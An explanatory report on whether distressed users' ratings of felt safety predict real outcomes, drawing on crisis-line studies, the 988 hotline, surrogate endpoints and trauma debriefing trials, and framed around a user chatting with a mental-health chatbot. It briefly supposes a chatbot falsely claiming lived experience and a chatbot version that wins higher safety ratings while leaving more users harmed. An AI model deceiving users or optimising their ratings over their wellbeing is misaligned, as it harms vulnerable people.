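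Predictability supports trust, though it is not one of the six principles. A chatbot can be as patient at two in the morning as at noon, and it can warn Petra before it changes the subject. An unexplained refusal would undermine that trust, and so would emergency services arriving without her agreement. An update that changes how the chatbot responds could also undermine it.

Peer support is harder for a chatbot to provide, because SAMHSA defines peers as people who have lived through trauma themselves. If the chatbot tells Petra that it knows from experience how she feels, it sounds warmer but deceives her, which breaks the principle of transparency. It can still help her find a group of people who have been through something similar.

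Much of SAMHSA's advice depends on accountability, though it isn't a separate principle either. The agency wants an identified person or office to be responsible for trauma-informed work, and it wants survivors to have a real say in how a service operates. Petra can rate her chat, but the chatbot can't be held accountable for what it told her, and she has no say in the rules it follows. Those responsibilities fall to the company. It could appoint someone to investigate complaints, and it could give trauma survivors a say in the chatbot's design.

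## What crisis-line studies found about callers' reports and later outcomes

Crisis lines are the closest human equivalent to Petra's late-night chat. Someone in distress phones or messages a stranger, usually for free and without giving a name, and the two may never speak again. The stranger, a trained volunteer or employee, can ask about suicide and help the caller plan the next few hours. Researchers have interviewed callers afterwards, listened in on calls and checked death records, so they know more about what happens after a conversation with a crisis counsellor than after one with a chatbot.

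Crisis lines also compete with generative AI. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, surveyed adults under 50 about where they look for support. Far more of them named generative AI than the US national crisis line, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

Most studies of crisis lines are weak. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. They rated 80% of them at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. About half collected no data after the contact ended, many left out the callers in most danger, and most had no comparison group. The reviewers concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking, though they thought the results supported keeping and expanding the services.

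A newer review by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, is more favourable. It covers 24 studies, 16 of them on telephone, chat or text services, and reports that contact with counsellors consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts, mostly in the short term. However, the reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, and they included several that Hoffberg and colleagues had rated at high risk of bias.

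### What callers believe

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called the Lifeline, the US national crisis line, in 2020 or 2021. The interviews were on average 13 days after the call. Almost everyone (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done a little or a lot to stop them from killing themselves. Only three people thought it had made things worse.

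Both answers measure perceived effectiveness. The second is a claim about what would have happened without the call, and it is hard to reconcile with some of the callers' other answers. A quarter of them (111 people) said that when they called they had been "not at all likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts. Only 44 callers said that the question about being stopped did not apply to them, seven said that the call had not stopped them at all, and three gave no answer. So at least 57 of those 111 people said that the call had stopped them.

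Those callers may have meant something looser, for instance that the call had kept the thoughts from getting stronger. That is a good reason to call a crisis line, but it means we can't read the 88.1% as the share of callers whose lives the Lifeline saved.

The interviewers also asked whether callers had thought about killing themselves since the call, and 177 (40.8%) said they had. At least 164 of these 177 had also said that the call helped. Both answers can be true, because a call can get someone through a dangerous night without resolving what made them suicidal. But a crisis line that asked only whether the call helped would not learn how many callers had suicidal thoughts afterward.

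The study also missed some of the callers who matter most:

- Counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, so the study says little about the most dangerous calls.
- They made the invitation at the end of the call, which left out anyone who had hung up in frustration.
- Nobody under 18 could take part, and neither could anyone who did not speak English.
- Counsellors asked 1,169 callers for permission to pass on their details, and 900 agreed. The researchers selected 642 of them, but could not reach 141, and another 42 declined.

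Gould and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors may have been selective about which callers they approached, and that those who agreed may differ from those who refused.

Ratings of follow-up calls are nearly as high. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, a 2018 study by Gould, Lake and colleagues, evaluated a programme in which counsellors phoned suicidal callers again after the crisis. Of the clients interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. Callers with high risk scores or earlier suicide attempts were more likely to say so. This makes sense because they were at greater risk, but it also means that a service could get excellent ratings from people who remain in considerable danger.

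### Helpful, but no less suicidal

Chat and text services often survey users right after the conversation, and some ask about suicidal feelings as well as helpfulness. Spahn and colleagues summarise a study of the Lifeline's chat service in which 13,130 users completed the survey. Two-thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, but only 45% felt less suicidal by the end. At least one in five suicidal users therefore found the chat helpful without feeling less suicidal.

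Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, seems to show a larger gap, but some of it may come from comparing different groups. Nearly 90% of the texters surveyed called the conversation helpful, while nearly half of the suicidal texters felt less suicidal. Gould and colleagues point out that the first figure includes texters who were not suicidal.

When a Canadian text service surveyed its users, between 77% and 79% rated the session as helpful and 78% said they were less upset, but only 54% felt better able to cope.

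How researchers collect ratings may also affect them. The Lifeline's helpfulness rating was 97.7% among suicidal callers, who were interviewed, and 66.8% among suicidal chat users, who filled in automated surveys. Gould and colleagues suggest that differences in the users or in the collection method could explain the gap. People may find it harder to tell a friendly interviewer than a web form that a crisis line didn't help.

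People can also feel accepted without feeling better. A Dutch suicide prevention service ran a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Users said they felt accepted and understood there and liked being anonymous. But in a survey of 106 users, 53% reported no change after using the forum, 35% felt better and 12% felt worse. About 22% had found other people's posts distressing.

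### The following weeks

Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, studied 1,085 suicidal people who phoned eight American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Callers rated their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die at the start and end of the call, and 380 of them (35%) gave a follow-up interview within about three weeks.

Ratings of hopelessness, pain and intent to die all fell during the call. Over the following weeks hopelessness and pain kept falling, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of the callers had suicidal thoughts again. An evaluator who tracked only hopelessness would have seen steady improvement and missed both of these results.

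Callers' intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of whether they later had suicidal thoughts, made plans or attempted suicide. Intent is also self-reported, but it concerns suicide rather than the service.

The 43.2% is close to the 40.8% that Gould and colleagues found nearly two decades later, so it may be fairly typical for suicidal thoughts to return in around two callers in five. Neither study had a comparison group, so neither shows whether the calls made such a return more or less common. The earlier study also lost touch with nearly two-thirds of its callers.

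A companion study followed people who had called in a crisis but were not suicidal. Hoffberg and colleagues report that the researchers reached about half of the 1,617 callers, and that 11.7% of those reached had had suicidal thoughts since the call. This happened even though callers' distress, anxiety and hopelessness had kept falling on average. A caller who is not suicidal during the call can therefore become suicidal soon afterwards.

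### Whether callers did what they planned

Callers often leave with a plan, and researchers can check later whether they followed it. In the companion study, roughly 460 people, more than half of those reached, had agreed an action plan with their counsellor, and all but 35 had carried out at least some of it. But of the 392 people whom counsellors had referred to a mental health service, only a third had made or kept an appointment.

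Another Lifeline study found that 42% of callers followed through on a referral. How depressed or suicidal callers were made no detectable difference, but insurance and current treatment did. Of insured callers, 60% used the referral, compared with 36% of uninsured callers. Among callers already in treatment, 77% used it, compared with 26% of those who weren't. A good conversation may persuade someone to see a therapist, but they may still be unable to afford the appointment.

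Veterans have easier access to care than other callers, and their records are easier to trace. Researchers matched calls to the Veterans Crisis Line with the medical files of 13,444 callers whom counsellors had referred for care. Within seven days, 91% of those who had used veterans' health services before were seen in person, as were 71% of those who had not. Medical records don't depend on callers answering follow-up calls or remembering correctly. But most of these veterans were already patients, and some would have had an appointment that week anyway.

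Researchers in Quebec asked callers a week after their call whether they had done what they told the counsellor they would do. About 42% had and 40% had not, while 69% were satisfied with the help. These figures are unreliable because the researchers reached fewer than one in ten of the callers. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people keep promises they make at the end of a conversation.

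Hoffberg and colleagues found only one randomised trial that measured later outcomes. Its participants were relatives and friends who had phoned about a suicidal man who would not seek help himself, rather than callers who were suicidal. The trial compared four support programmes for these relatives and friends. They reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts among the men over the next six months, but the improvement did not differ between programmes, and relatives and friends can't always know what someone is thinking. Hoffberg and colleagues also found mistakes in the trial's reported numbers and high dropout, which cast doubt on the results.

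### What trained listeners heard

Callers' ratings may reflect gratitude, politeness or relief. Silent monitoring avoids this by having trained raters listen to calls without taking part and score what happens. The raters can also score calls from people who would never have answered a survey.

Brian Mishara and colleagues used this method on 1,431 calls to an American network of crisis lines in 2003 and 2004. Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers' moods improved on average, although many individual measures did not change significantly. Callers tended to improve more when the helper was supportive, made good contact and worked with them on the problem. The raters agreed well on how helpers behaved.

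The researchers also heard failures that a survey would probably have missed. In half of the calls, helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts, and in 15.6% they fell below minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told a suicidal caller to go ahead. The researchers twice had to start an emergency response themselves because the helper had not. The network's average was good despite these failures, so an average can hide the calls that most need attention.

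The Quebec study shows another problem with averages. Monitors rated suicidal urgency in 1,206 calls on a seven-point scale, from thoughts of suicide without a plan to a decision to act within 24 hours. Average urgency fell significantly, but individual scores fell in only 16% of calls, rose in 7.8%, and stayed the same in 76%. Some callers whose scores did not change may have started at the bottom of the scale, where their scores could not fall further.

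Helpers' experience seemed to matter more than whether they were paid. Volunteers and paid staff had similar results, but urgency rose in 5.4% of calls with helpers who had more than 140 hours' experience and in 12.2% of calls with less experienced ones. This doesn't prove that practice makes helpers better, because better helpers may also stay longer.

Two raters who listened to 100 recorded calls to an Australian helpline for young people found that suicidal thoughts decreased significantly during the call, although 14% of the callers were still suicidal at the end. In California, monitors compared crisis lines inside and outside the Lifeline network. Counsellors in the network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% outside it, and their callers were more likely to become less distressed. The centres also differed in other ways, but asking about suicide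 more often evidently did not stop callers from feeling relief.

A Dutch team rated the transcripts of 526 crisis chats, and summaries of the results differ in how favourable they are. Spahn and colleagues describe the effects as positive overall and comparable to those of telephone lines. Hoffberg and colleagues emphasise that 33.1% of users did not seem to feel better, while 20.2% did, and that raters could not tell in 64.1% of chats whether the user's ambivalence about suicide had changed. Raters have little evidence of how a user feels when the chat ends with a brief sign-off such as "thanks, bye".

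Silent monitoring has its own weaknesses. A counsellor's warmth may affect how the rater scores the caller's mood. Callers can hide suicidal thoughts from the rater as easily as from the counsellor. Monitoring also ends with the call, so raters don't observe what happens to the caller afterwards.

### A randomised trial of training

The best evidence that a counsellor's behaviour affects callers comes from a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2013. The Lifeline was introducing Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, a course in talking to people who are considering suicide. Centres received the course in a random order, so researchers could compare trained counsellors with those not yet trained. Silent monitors scored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009.

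| How the caller seemed by the end of the call | Odds ratio, trained vs untrained counsellors (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 (1.39–2.18) |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 (1.18–1.82) |
| More hopeful | 1.35 (1.04–1.77) |
| Less depressed | 1.31 (1.01–1.71) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the change was more common with trained counsellors. If 40 of every 100 callers seemed less suicidal after talking to an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 54 of every 100 did after talking to a trained one. The lower ends of the intervals for hope and depression are close to 1, so those effects could be very small.

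Trained counsellors more often explored callers' reasons for living and their ambivalence about dying, but were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or earlier attempts. The improvement therefore probably came from how counsellors talked with callers about living and dying rather than from more thorough risk assessment.

This is the kind of comparison meant by "a different conversation" in the definition of harm reduction. It does not show what would have happened without any call, and nobody followed the callers afterwards. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors may well have done better in the following weeks too, since intent at the end of a call predicted later suicidality in the 2007 study. But that is a guess, because a change that predicts a good outcome on average doesn't always produce one when training causes the change.

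Training counsellors does not always help. A Dutch chat service trained counsellors in motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out a person's own reasons for change. Users' suicidal thoughts decreased by the end of the chat by about the same amount whether or not their counsellor had had this training.

### Suicides among helpline users in Hong Kong

Death records cover people who never answer a survey, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the service. They also let researchers measure deaths, which are too rare for a study of a few hundred callers.

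In the only study that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, researchers in Hong Kong matched older people who had used a telephone helpline with the Coroner's Court's records of suicides from 2012 to 2015. They matched by identity card number, so they did not need to contact anyone.

| Suicides per 100,000 older people | Helpline users | General older population |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86.3 | 32.6 |
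| Women | 42.8 | 16.7 |

Helpline users died by suicide at about 2.6 times the general rate. People who use a helpline are more likely than others to be lonely, ill or in despair, and those problems raise their risk before they call. Hospital patients likewise die at a higher rate than people at home, mainly because they are sicker. We therefore can't conclude from the higher suicide rate that the helpline put its users in danger or failed.

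The study can't show whether the helpline prevented suicides or increased them, because it compared callers with the general population and not with equally troubled people who had no helpline. If the suicide rate among the men would have been 120 per 100,000 without the helpline, the service prevented more than a quarter of the suicides, but if the rate would have been 70, calling increased them.

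A study can therefore measure deaths almost perfectly and still not show a service's effect. Its low risk of bias means that the researchers counted deaths carefully, and their results help identify the users who most need follow-up. Among helpline users, the risk of death was higher for men, the oldest people, those who lived alone and those who reported a mental illness.

Likewise, the suicide rate among a chatbot's heavy users would not by itself show whether the chatbot had harmed them or was safe.

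### Deaths after the launch of 988

In July 2022 the Lifeline replaced its ten-digit number with 988, and the US government put more than $1.5 billion into expanding the service. Monthly contacts have since risen from about 277,000 in June 2022 to well over 600,000, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). If talking to a crisis counsellor prevents suicides, such a large increase might show up in national suicide statistics.

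In a study published in *JAMA* in April 2026, Vishal Patel, Michael Liu and Anupam Jena examined whether suicide deaths fell after the 988 Lifeline launched. They used the trend and seasonal pattern in suicide deaths from 1999 until the launch to project how many people would have died if both had continued. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the projection for ages 15 to 34 was 39,901 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 fewer, or 11.0% (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

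The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the projection, not the possibility that the trend was about to change anyway. Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) reports that the suicide rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, and that three years after the launch it had fallen to about 15. The fall is therefore not just a product of the projection, but its cause is harder to establish.

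The researchers made several comparisons to test whether 988 was responsible:

| Comparison | Change from the expected number of deaths |
|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 34, whole country | 11.0% lower |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146.2%) | 18.2% lower |
| Ages 15 to 34, ten states where answered calls rose least (by 23.6%) | 10.6% lower |
| Ages 65 and over, who use the line less | 4.5% lower |
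| Young people in England, which had no similar launch | No similar fall |
| Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line should not affect | No significant change |

The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the projection. Together, these checks make a statistical accident or a worldwide trend less likely, but they do less to rule out other changes within the United States.

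The state comparison is weaker evidence for 988 than it first appears. Deaths fell by 10.6% even in states where calls had risen by less than a quarter. Extending a straight line through the averages for the two groups of states gives a fall of about 9% where calls did not rise at all. This calculation is crude, and 988 could have helped in ways that call numbers don't measure, such as through texts. But it suggests that something other than extra calls accounts for much of the decline.

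Other changes could plausibly explain the fall. KFF reports that mobile crisis teams handled 40% more cases than in 2022, and that visits to crisis stabilisation centres more than doubled. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that states where 988 use grew most may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that their study can't prove 988 caused the fall. *Interpreting Between-State Variation in 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Call Volume Rates*, a letter in a psychiatric journal, had already warned that comparing states' call rates can be "apples to oranges". Comparing how much each state's calls grew avoids only some of this problem.

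The choice of age group also calls for some caution. Patel told Harvard Gazette that the effect looked slight when the team first examined all ages together, and that the decline among young people appeared when they broke the data down. Young adults use 988 the most, so they were a sensible group to examine, but a researcher who looks at enough groups will eventually find a striking result by chance. Jill Harkavy-Friedman, who leads research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called the findings "very heartening" but wanted other studies to replicate them (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*).

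### A study that found no effect

Four months later, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) reached a different result in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*. Before 988, some states had been much worse than others at answering their own calls, so they had the most to gain from the new money. If better crisis lines save lives, suicides should have fallen more in those states than in states that were already coping. The three economists tested this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in one group with the change in another.

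The states that had been struggling began to answer many more of their own calls, but their suicide deaths did not fall detectably more than elsewhere. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. Hansen and colleagues also found no significant improvement in the population's overall mental health.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. When a state can't answer a call, the Lifeline passes it to a national backup centre, where a counsellor may still pick up. Hansen and colleagues were therefore partly comparing local counsellors with distant ones, rather than answered calls with unanswered ones. Their method also detects only differences between states, so it would have missed the effect if the easier number saved lives equally in every state.

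Hansen and colleagues' result still seriously weakens the evidence for 988 from differences between states. Patel and colleagues found larger falls in deaths where calls grew most, but growth in calls partly reflects what each state chose to do. Hansen and colleagues used gaps in capacity that existed before the launch, so a state's later efforts could not have created them. 988 may have prevented some deaths among young people, but the fall of 4,372 deaths is unexplained and should not be read as the number of lives the line saved.

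Neither study can link what callers felt to deaths that occurred or were prevented, because death certificates don't record whether someone had called 988 or found the counsellor kind. The interviews are still the best evidence for that link.

### Which reports tracked later suicidal thoughts

Gould and colleagues asked their 437 callers many questions besides whether the call had helped, and looked at whether several of the answers were related to the return of suicidal thoughts. The table combines their results with the main finding from 2007.

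| What callers reported | Link with suicidal thoughts after the call |
|---|---|
| Intent to die at the end of the call | The strongest predictor in Gould, Kalafat and colleagues |
| How likely they had been to act when they called | Thoughts returned in 51.6% of those "extremely likely" to act and 27.9% of those "not at all likely" |
| How much they had wanted to die when they called | Odds 34% higher for each step on a five-point scale |
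| A supportive, attentive counsellor | Odds 24% lower for each step on a four-level scale |
| A counsellor who worked with them on their problems | Odds 13% lower for each step on an eight-level scale |
| A counsellor who explored their suicidal thoughts and how to stay safe | Odds 13% lower for each step on an eight-level scale |
| A plan for staying safe, or a referral | No clear link |

Of the measures in this research, the supportive-counsellor scale comes closest to measuring felt safety. Its items include whether the counsellor made it comfortable to share concerns, listened, and helped the caller to feel less alone. Callers who gave higher scores were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. From the bottom of the scale to the top, the odds fall by roughly 55% to 60%, as they do on the other two counsellor scales, which cover practical help and talking about suicide directly. The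 difference per step looks larger on the supportive-counsellor scale only because it has fewer steps.

This is the best evidence from crisis lines that felt safety is associated with a later outcome, but it has two weaknesses. Callers rated the counsellor in the same interview in which they said whether the thoughts had returned, so someone who had had a terrible week may have remembered the call less kindly. The researchers also chose not to adjust for how suicidal callers had been at the start, reasoning that reducing this risk is part of the counsellor's job. But callers in less danger may find it easier to connect with a counsellor and may also be less likely to have the thoughts again. If so, a difference that existed before the call would look like an effect of the connection.

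Whether the call "helped" is much less informative, because all but ten callers said it did. Suicidal thoughts returned in 40.8% of callers overall. Among those who felt helped, the rate must have been between about 39%, if the thoughts returned in all ten of the others, and about 42%, if they returned in none. Knowing that a caller felt helped therefore barely improves a counsellor's estimate of whether the thoughts will return. Whether the call helped "a lot" or "a little" might be more useful, but Gould and colleagues did not compare helpfulness with renewed thoughts.

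Other results suggest that callers can rate a call highly and still do poorly afterward. Callers who had been closest to acting on their suicidal thoughts were more likely to have them again, but they rated the call as highly as everyone else did. Callers already in treatment also rated it as highly as the others, though half of them had suicidal thoughts again, compared with a third of the others. A crisis line could not have used these ratings to identify the callers who most needed a second call.

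The pattern was the opposite for safety plans. Callers who had made a plan for future crises were more likely to say that the call had stopped them a lot from killing themselves (73.4%, compared with 57.1%), but they were not clearly less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. A plan can still be useful if the thoughts return, because it is meant to help people get through them without acting on them. Gould and colleagues cite a study of emergency patients in which safety planning with follow-up was associated with less suicidal behaviour. In their own interviews, they did not compare how often callers with and without plans had attempted suicide, so we can't tell whether the callers who credited their plans were right.

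## When a feeling can stand in for an outcome

Gould and colleagues report that callers who found their counsellor supportive were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. Even if people who feel safe do better than others in every group studied, a crisis line or chatbot company can still choose the more harmful version of its service if it asks people how safe they felt and keeps the version that gets better answers. It would be using the feeling as a surrogate for the outcome, much as cancer researchers measure how tumours respond to a drug instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

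### Two versions of a chatbot

Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 distressed users to version A of a chatbot and another 1,000 to version B. After the conversation, each user reports whether they felt safe. A month later, researchers reach every user and find out who has come to harm.

| | Users who felt safe | Users who did not | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 of 500 harmed (4%) | 50 of 500 harmed (10%) | 70 of 1,000 harmed (7%) |
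| Version B | 56 of 800 harmed (7%) | 28 of 200 harmed (14%) | 84 of 1,000 harmed (8.4%) |

In both versions, users who felt safe came to harm at most half as often as the others. In version A, the rates were 4% and 10%. An analyst who had seen only those results might expect version B, where 80% of users felt safe, to do well, with 5.2% of users coming to harm. The actual figure was 8.4%. Version B made 300 more people feel safe than version A did, but 14 more people came to harm.

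This could happen if people who are already recovering find it easier to relax with any chatbot. They would feel safer and do better afterwards even if the feeling had no effect on them. Version B might then make many of the people who aren't recovering feel safe by never suggesting that they talk to anyone else, and some of them would miss help they needed.

The rates in the first two columns also exaggerate how much worse B is, because some users have changed columns. Suppose 300 people would feel unsafe with A but safe with B, and 25 of them would come to harm with either version. Moving them to the group that felt safe raises the harm rate in both groups, to 5.6% among users who felt safe and 12.5% among those who did not, although the same 70 people come to harm. A fair comparison therefore has to include everyone who used each version, whether or not they felt safe.

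### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods, explains, a test of whether two treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome. Prentice turned this into conditions that researchers can check. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, an effect on the surrogate has to change the average outcome, and the surrogate has to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. For a chatbot, the last condition can be written like this:

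P(harm | felt safety, version) = P(harm | felt safety)

Once we know whether a user felt safe, learning which version they used should not change our estimate of their risk. Felt safety fails this test in the example, because users who felt safe had a 4% risk with version A and 7% with version B.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that a single trial rarely includes enough people to confirm the last condition. A company with enough data on harm to check that condition could simply compare the harm directly. And even if felt safety met the criteria for versions A and B, version C might affect users in some other way.

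A treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a treatment that improves the surrogate but also carries a risk of lethal toxicity. If that risk grows along with the benefit, patients may live no longer even though the surrogate keeps improving. The surrogate can still predict which patients will live longest.

For this reason, statisticians distinguish between a link across individuals, where people who score better on the surrogate tend to have better outcomes, and a link between treatment effects, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more. A company choosing between versions needs to know whether the second link holds.

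In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues followed young callers to a suicide prevention hotline in Beijing who had recently attempted suicide, were in immediate danger when they called, or planned to act within three days. Callers whose suicidal intent fell during the call were less likely to attempt suicide or die by suicide over the following year. Their hazard ratio was 0.56, so at any given time their risk was 44% lower than that of comparable callers whose intent had not fallen.

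Wu and colleagues conclude that counsellors should prioritise reducing intent and distress. That is sensible advice, but callers who calm down easily may already have been in less danger, so calming more callers might not prevent any attempts. A drop in reported intent was also a poor guide to what individual callers would do. Of the 278 who later engaged in a suicidal act, 122 had reported lower intent by the end of the call.

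Researchers need many randomised comparisons to estimate how treatment effects on felt safety relate to treatment effects on harm. Each comparison gives one point on a graph, with the difference in felt safety on one axis and the difference in harm on the other. If the points lie close to a line, felt safety can help predict how a new version will affect harm. A single version would give no points, even with a million users, because there would be nothing to compare it with. No such collection of trials seems to exist for felt safety.

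Irregular heartbeats are more common in people who later die of heart problems, and regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", which Version B also shows. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

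### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is a closer precedent, because it is a conversation and many people liked it. Soon after a traumatic event, a helper asks someone to go over what happened, what they thought and how they felt, and explains that strong reactions are normal. The practice spread quickly from the 1980s because people hoped it would prevent PTSD. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) notes that debriefing became compulsory for bank employees in Britain and Australia and in some British police forces.

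Justin Kenardy and colleagues studied 195 people who had helped after an earthquake in Australia. Of the 62 who had been debriefed, 80% rated it as helpful, but over the next two years the debriefed helpers improved less than the others. *The influence of occupational debriefing on post-traumatic stress symptomatology* (Carlier, 2000) compared 86 police officers who had three debriefing sessions with 157 who had none. The debriefed officers were highly satisfied, but they had more PTSD symptoms after a week and were no better off after six months. In both studies, the people who received debriefing may have had a worse experience to begin with.

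Randomised trials largely avoid that problem. *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) studied 1,041 women in Australia who had given birth by caesarean section or with instruments such as forceps. Half were offered a conversation with a midwife about the birth before they left hospital, and 94% of those who rated it called it helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of the debriefing group were depressed, compared with 14% of the others. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign of the benefit that the ratings might have suggested. *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth* (Small, Lumley and Toomey, 2006) reports a postal follow-up four to six years after the birth. About half of the women replied, and the two groups were in similar health.

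Two trials with long follow-up suggested that debriefing does harm. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, found that 26% of debriefed patients had PTSD after 13 months, compared with 9% of those who were not debriefed. However, the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more symptoms at the start, and both made a poor outcome more likely.

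The other trial, reported by Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues (2000) in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, involved people in hospital after road accidents. Three years later, the researchers traced 61 of the original 106 patients. Those who had received an hour of debriefing reported more pain, psychiatric symptoms and trouble with everyday life than those who had not. Among the patients who were most distressed at the start, those who were debriefed stayed ill while the others recovered. This finding is alarming, but only about 17 patients were in the highly distressed group, and those who received debriefing had more severe injuries. Adjusting for the injuries weakened the result only slightly.

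In a Cochrane systematic review of 15 trials, Rose and colleagues found that a single session of individual debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce depression or anxiety, and they recommended an end to compulsory debriefing. Most of the trials were of poor quality, but the lack of benefit is fairly well established because it appeared in trials with quite different participants. The evidence of harm depends mostly on the trials with burns patients and road-accident victims. Rose and colleagues also warned that client satisfaction is no substitute for evidence, even when people clearly need help.

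Later research has not supported the practice. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, included four controlled studies with significant benefits and one with significant harm, but found no consistent benefit overall. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, published in June 2026, found that debriefing did no better than inactive comparison conditions and sometimes did worse than no treatment.

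Researchers still don't know why debriefing might harm people. Rose and colleagues suggest that a single session brings back the memory without leaving time for the distress to fade, whereas exposure therapy returns to the memory repeatedly. Debriefing might also lead people to expect symptoms they would not otherwise have developed, or interfere with a useful attempt to put the event out of their minds.

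Petra's chat differed from the debriefing sessions because she started it herself, chose what to talk about, and wasn't made to relive a traumatic event. Rose and colleagues thought that letting the client lead the account might be safer than insisting on a full retelling. The debriefing trials are therefore weak evidence that chatbots harm people, but much stronger evidence against judging a conversation by its ratings.

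### Why people misjudge what would have happened

Most people who go through a traumatic event get better without treatment, and PTSD becomes much less common over the first year. Rose and colleagues describe a Dutch trial in which 236 people received emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or nothing. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. People who recovered after debriefing could credit the session, even though the control group recovered just as well without one.

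This mistake is easier to make because people often seek help when they feel worse than usual. Petra opened the app at such a time, and people tend to feel better after an unusually bad moment whatever they do. She can observe only that she felt terrible, had the conversation and then felt better.

People also revise their memory of how much they needed help. In an experiment by Devilly and Annab (2008), people watched a distressing video and some then took part in a debriefing. The debriefing made no significant difference to their distress or trauma symptoms, but those who had taken part later recalled a stronger wish to talk to someone about the video. Devilly and Annab suggest that cognitive dissonance may explain this, because people are uncomfortable with having spent time on something they didn't need and so come to believe that they needed it.

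In a 1984 study, Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve grades, but by the end, students who had taken it remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported at the time, so they seemed to have improved. Students on the waiting list remembered their earlier ratings more accurately. A rating given after a crisis may contain the same mistake if the user remembers the crisis as more dangerous than it was.

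The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When interviewers asked suicidal Lifeline callers directly, 88.1% said the call had helped stop them from killing themselves. In an earlier study, suicidal callers answered an open question about what had been helpful, and only 11.6% said the call had prevented them from killing or harming themselves, according to Joiner (2007). The studies covered different callers and years, but the wording probably explains part of the gap, because people leave out much that is true when they answer an open question.

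### Alliance and satisfaction in psychotherapy

Researchers have studied the link between a client's experience and later outcomes far more in psychotherapy than in chatbot conversations. Psychotherapy studies usually measure the therapeutic alliance, which includes how far client and therapist agree on goals and methods. In 2018 Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

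A correlation of that size is useful but modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41 of every 100 with a below-average alliance. The link was about as strong in internet-based therapy, although those programmes generally involved a human therapist.

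Some of the correlation arises because patients who are getting better think more highly of their therapist. Flückiger and colleagues later examined records of individual patients' early sessions and found that a stronger alliance preceded milder symptoms at the next session, and that milder symptoms also preceded a stronger alliance. This is better evidence that the alliance helps than a single rating at the end of treatment could be.

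A 2007 study by Scott Baldwin and colleagues comes closer to comparing two versions of a service. Among 331 patients of 80 therapists, the therapists who formed stronger alliances on average had patients who improved more. But among patients who shared a therapist, those with a stronger alliance did no better than the rest. This suggests that a service's average alliance rating can carry information about its results, which is encouraging for using such ratings to compare chatbots. However, the therapists may also have differed in other skills, and the study did not assign patients to them at random.

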